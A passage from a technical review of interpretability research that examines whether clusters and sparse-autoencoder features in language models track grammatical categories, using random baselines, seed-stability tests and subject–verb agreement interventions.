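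The number of matches a random network would produce probably depends on its starting vectors. If these are also random, the vectors for *dog* and *cat* are no more alike than those for *dog* and *of*. Six different nouns could then form a cluster only for some other reason, such as sharing a subword or often following *the*. If the network keeps the trained starting vectors, many more clusters could match, because a probe can tag most tokens correctly from such vectors alone. Durrani and colleagues require several word types per cluster, which excludes single-word matches but not matches that come from the trained starting vectors.

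The main cluster studies compare trained models with one another or with fine-tuned versions. Among the methods that group words, Fu and Lapata's random states are the closest to an untrained control, but they still relied on the trained BERT. Counting the clusters that match linguistic categories in a BERT with random weights would show how many of the matches depend on what BERT has learned, and would need no new method.

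### Random parts in the autoencoder

An autoencoder may fail to find grammatical structure even if a language model represents it clearly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from known directions. Each vector had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as words are in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If language models are similar, a rare category such as interjections is less likely to get its own feature than a common one, however clearly the model represents it.

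Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at, or held close to, their random starting values. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual measures:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the features' explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
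| Predicting known categories from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The least restricted version still leaves a lot of room for learning. It requires each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the starting direction r and a useful direction m are perpendicular unit vectors, training can reach 0.8r + 0.6m, which has a similarity of 0.6 with m, so the feature is far from random. But the comparison shows that a feature can predict a category well without pointing in exactly the direction the model uses. Good prediction of parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own categories.

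### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random values at which an autoencoder's weights start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two autoencoders that differed only in their seed, with the same language model, text and text order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

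Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared between runs for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other run. Some of these had good explanations. One was active on definite articles and other common words in legal text, but its closest match in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Both runs had a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as *often*.

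The part-of-speech study also used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Llama-3-8B, although for a different part of the network. Training with another seed might therefore not produce the same 81 adjective features. But features that help cover a whole part of speech may be more reproducible than most.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 features in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable and recurred in at most 5%.

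Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable features. Removing stable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much more, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for the difference in activity. The automatic explanations of stable features more often described phrases, syntactic roles and constructions. The word "phrase" occurred in 32.0% of them, compared with 4.1% for unstable features. The word "substring" was more common in explanations of unstable features, occurring in 38.9% of them compared with 11.3% for stable features.

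When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still score highly. Repeating the autoencoder training therefore detects a difference between trained and random networks that explanation scores can miss.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Suppose that one run finds three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run finds these:

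(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

No feature from the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature from the second, so none of them counts as recurring. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features in GPT-2 changed from run to run but spanned much the same spaces.

For a category such as "adjective", it would therefore be better to compare whole groups of features between runs, because the individual features, and perhaps their number, could change while the group still covers the same space. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The basic ReLU version had under 1% unstable features, but it reconstructed the vectors less accurately than TopK. More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

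Ward's criterion has no random start, so the equivalent check for the BERT clusters would be to cluster a new sample of sentences.

### Intervening on subject–verb agreement

Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test of whether a model uses a feature, because a single grammatical property determines whether the verb is *is* or *are*. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used sparse features to trace the causal steps behind agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov adapted the test sentences from that study.

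Researchers can test a plural feature by running the model on *The keys on the table* and *The key on the table* and recording how active the feature is on each noun. They then run the plural phrase again with the feature on *keys* set to its value on *key* and the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model uses the feature for agreement, singular verbs should become more likely. The reverse test sets the feature on *key* to its value on *keys*.

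Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, such as *is* and *are*. For each pair, they took the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's. They combined these into one score, B, which gives less weight to unlikely verbs and penalises changes that affect more than the choice between singular and plural. The strength of a feature in the first test is:

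strength = (B after the change − B for the plural phrase) / (B for the singular phrase − B for the plural phrase)

If B is 2 for the singular phrase, −1 for the plural phrase and 0.5 after the change, the strength is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The feature then accounts for half of the difference. At a strength of 1, the change gives the plural phrase the same preference for singular verbs as the singular phrase.

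They tested three decoders with phrases of three kinds. This table gives the results for one leading feature from each model's embedding layer. The first number in each cell is the strength when a plural noun gets the singular value, and the second is the strength of the reverse change:

| Model | *The man in the park* | *The man that the dog sees* | *The man that the dog* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.19 |
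| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.26 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.96 |

In the first two kinds of phrase, the next verb agrees with *man*. In the third, it agrees with *dog*, so they changed that noun. A single feature can evidently account for much of a model's choice. The value of 1.10 means the altered plural phrases favoured singular verbs even more than real singular phrases did.

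Almost all the number features in the three models' embedding layers mark plurals. The only feature that marks singulars is in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mostly treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. A model can thus use the distinction between singular and plural without having a feature for singular nouns, so it may still use a category without a matching feature.

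In Pythia-70m, the plural is spread across several features. For phrases like *The man that the dog sees*, eight embedding features each had a strength of at least 0.20, and their strengths added up to 3.60. If each made a separate contribution, the total should be nearer 1, so the features probably overlap or interact. One is most active on words for people, such as *teachers* and *villagers*, another on words for objects, such as *lamps* and *buckets*, and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion, such as *poems* and *churches*. The larger models had fewer relevant features, and in each, one feature had the strongest effect on all three kinds of phrase.

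### When activity and effect differ

To find candidate features, Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for those with clearly different activity on singular and plural phrases. They used Cliff's delta, which compares every plural value with every singular one:

delta = share of comparisons where the plural value is higher − share where the singular value is higher

A delta of 1 means that every plural value is higher than every singular one. Features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7 were kept, then tested for an effect on the verb. In Pythia-70m, more features marked plural nouns than affected agreement. Counting matches for clusters or sparse features corresponds to only the first step, so some concepts that match "plural noun" may also have no effect on the choice of verb.

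Some features can change the output in experiments but don't normally play that role in the model. When researchers switched on one feature in Pythia-70m's fifth layer at the last word of phrases such as *The man that the dog sees*, the model strongly favoured plural verbs. But when they didn't intervene, the feature's activity there matched the number of *dog*, while the next verb has to agree with *man*. The model therefore doesn't use this feature for that agreement. Evidence of use requires both an effect on the output and the right activity in ordinary sentences.

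Interventions need a random baseline too. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features that help attention connect the last word of a phrase with its subject. They removed 1,024 features one at a time from the vector that controls this connection. In 11.04% of cases, or about 113 features, the link between a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature lost more than half its strength. Removing random directions had the same effect in 11.62% of cases, so they concluded that the features did not help explain the connection.

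The most convincing result concerns a mistake that Pythia-70m makes without any intervention. When the subject is plural, one of the model's features carries that information to every word of the clause that follows. This helps the model choose the main verb, but in *The boys that the mother*, the next verb should agree with *mother*. The feature still favours a plural verb, and removing it made singular verbs more likely. Because the feature was already active before the intervention, the result doesn't depend on giving the model an artificial input.

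### Grammatical features across languages

If a model uses the same feature for plural verbs in several languages, the feature can't simply stand for a list of English words. The leading plural-verb feature in Pythia-70m's output matrix gives some evidence of this. The words whose probability it raises most are mainly English forms such as *have* and *seem*, but they include Portuguese *são* and French *sont* (both "they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have"). Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't test agreement in Romance sentences, though, and these three verbs might be grouped partly because their meanings are so similar.

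Shared features in multilingual models might result from training on several languages at once. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) among studies that found partly shared structure in such models. They tested whether shared structure requires joint training by comparing models that were each trained on text in only one of nine languages.

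The similarity score is unaffected by rotation and is 1 if two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. For sentences and their translations, the average score over 36 language pairs was 0.78 in the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the translations were shuffled. For individual words, the score was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The word score is more relevant here because linguistic categories usually apply to words. Syntactic distance between the languages was the best single predictor of the sentence score, with a correlation of −0.64, so languages with similar syntax tended to have more similar arrangements.

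Zhou and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they rotated a vector from an English model to fit a German one and inserted it while the German model was completing a sentence about a country's capital. In most cases, the German model gave the English model's answer. It can evidently use information from a separately trained model. The test concerned facts, but one could test grammar by transferring the vector of an English plural subject and checking whether the German model switches from *ist* to *sind*.

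### Clusters as explanations of predictions

A cluster can't be switched off the way a sparse feature can, because it is a set of tokens, not a direction. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* uses clusters to explain single predictions. The method finds the words that contribute most to a prediction and looks up which clusters their vectors belong to. If *dull* contributed most to a negative rating and belongs to a cluster of words from negative film reviews, that cluster is the explanation.

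Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The vector for *dull* may lie in the cluster even though the classifier depends on something else in that vector. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* removes the concept's direction. Doing the same here would test whether the classifier depends on the concept, but on film reviews it could only show that the model uses a concept related to sentiment.

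The agreement test could be adapted to grammatical clusters by subtracting the mean of a cluster of singular nouns from the mean of a cluster of plural nouns and adding the difference to the vector for *key*. If *are* then became more likely, the direction between the clusters would affect agreement. This works best if both clusters contain forms of the same words, because the difference between singular foods and plural tools, for example, would mostly reflect meaning. As controls, one would also need to add random directions of the same length and the difference between two plural clusters, which should not change the verb.

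Replacing the whole vector with a cluster's mean would be a worse test, because it would also remove the word's identity. The shift may work better for some nouns than for others if the difference between singular and plural depends partly on the word, as Houghton and colleagues found for nouns and verbs.

### Computation or word statistics?

The agreement results and the stable features in GPT-2 both support the view that a model uses grammatical concepts to compute its predictions. The GPT-2 features often describe phrases and roles, and the model's predictions depend on them. The results from random networks support a more sceptical view, that many matches result from which words occur in the text and how often.

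These views are partly compatible. The plural features in the embedding layer depend only on the word, not on its sentence, and the model must have learned them from how words such as *keys* are distributed in text, but it still uses them to choose the verb. It is unclear whether models also have a concept of "plural" that is independent of particular words. The separate features for people and objects in Pythia-70m suggest that a small model has such a concept only in part. The single leading feature in each larger model could be closer to a general category, or it could just cover a longer list of words.

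Nouns with the same form in the singular and plural could help test whether the model uses a plural category that isn't tied to the form of the noun. In *That deer in the park* and *Those deer in the park*, *deer* starts with the same vector, so any difference in how the model represents its number must come from the context. If a plural feature in a later layer is active on *deer* only after *those*, and switching it off there makes the model more likely to continue with *is*, the model is using such a category. If switching it off changes nothing, the model may be taking the number directly from *those*.
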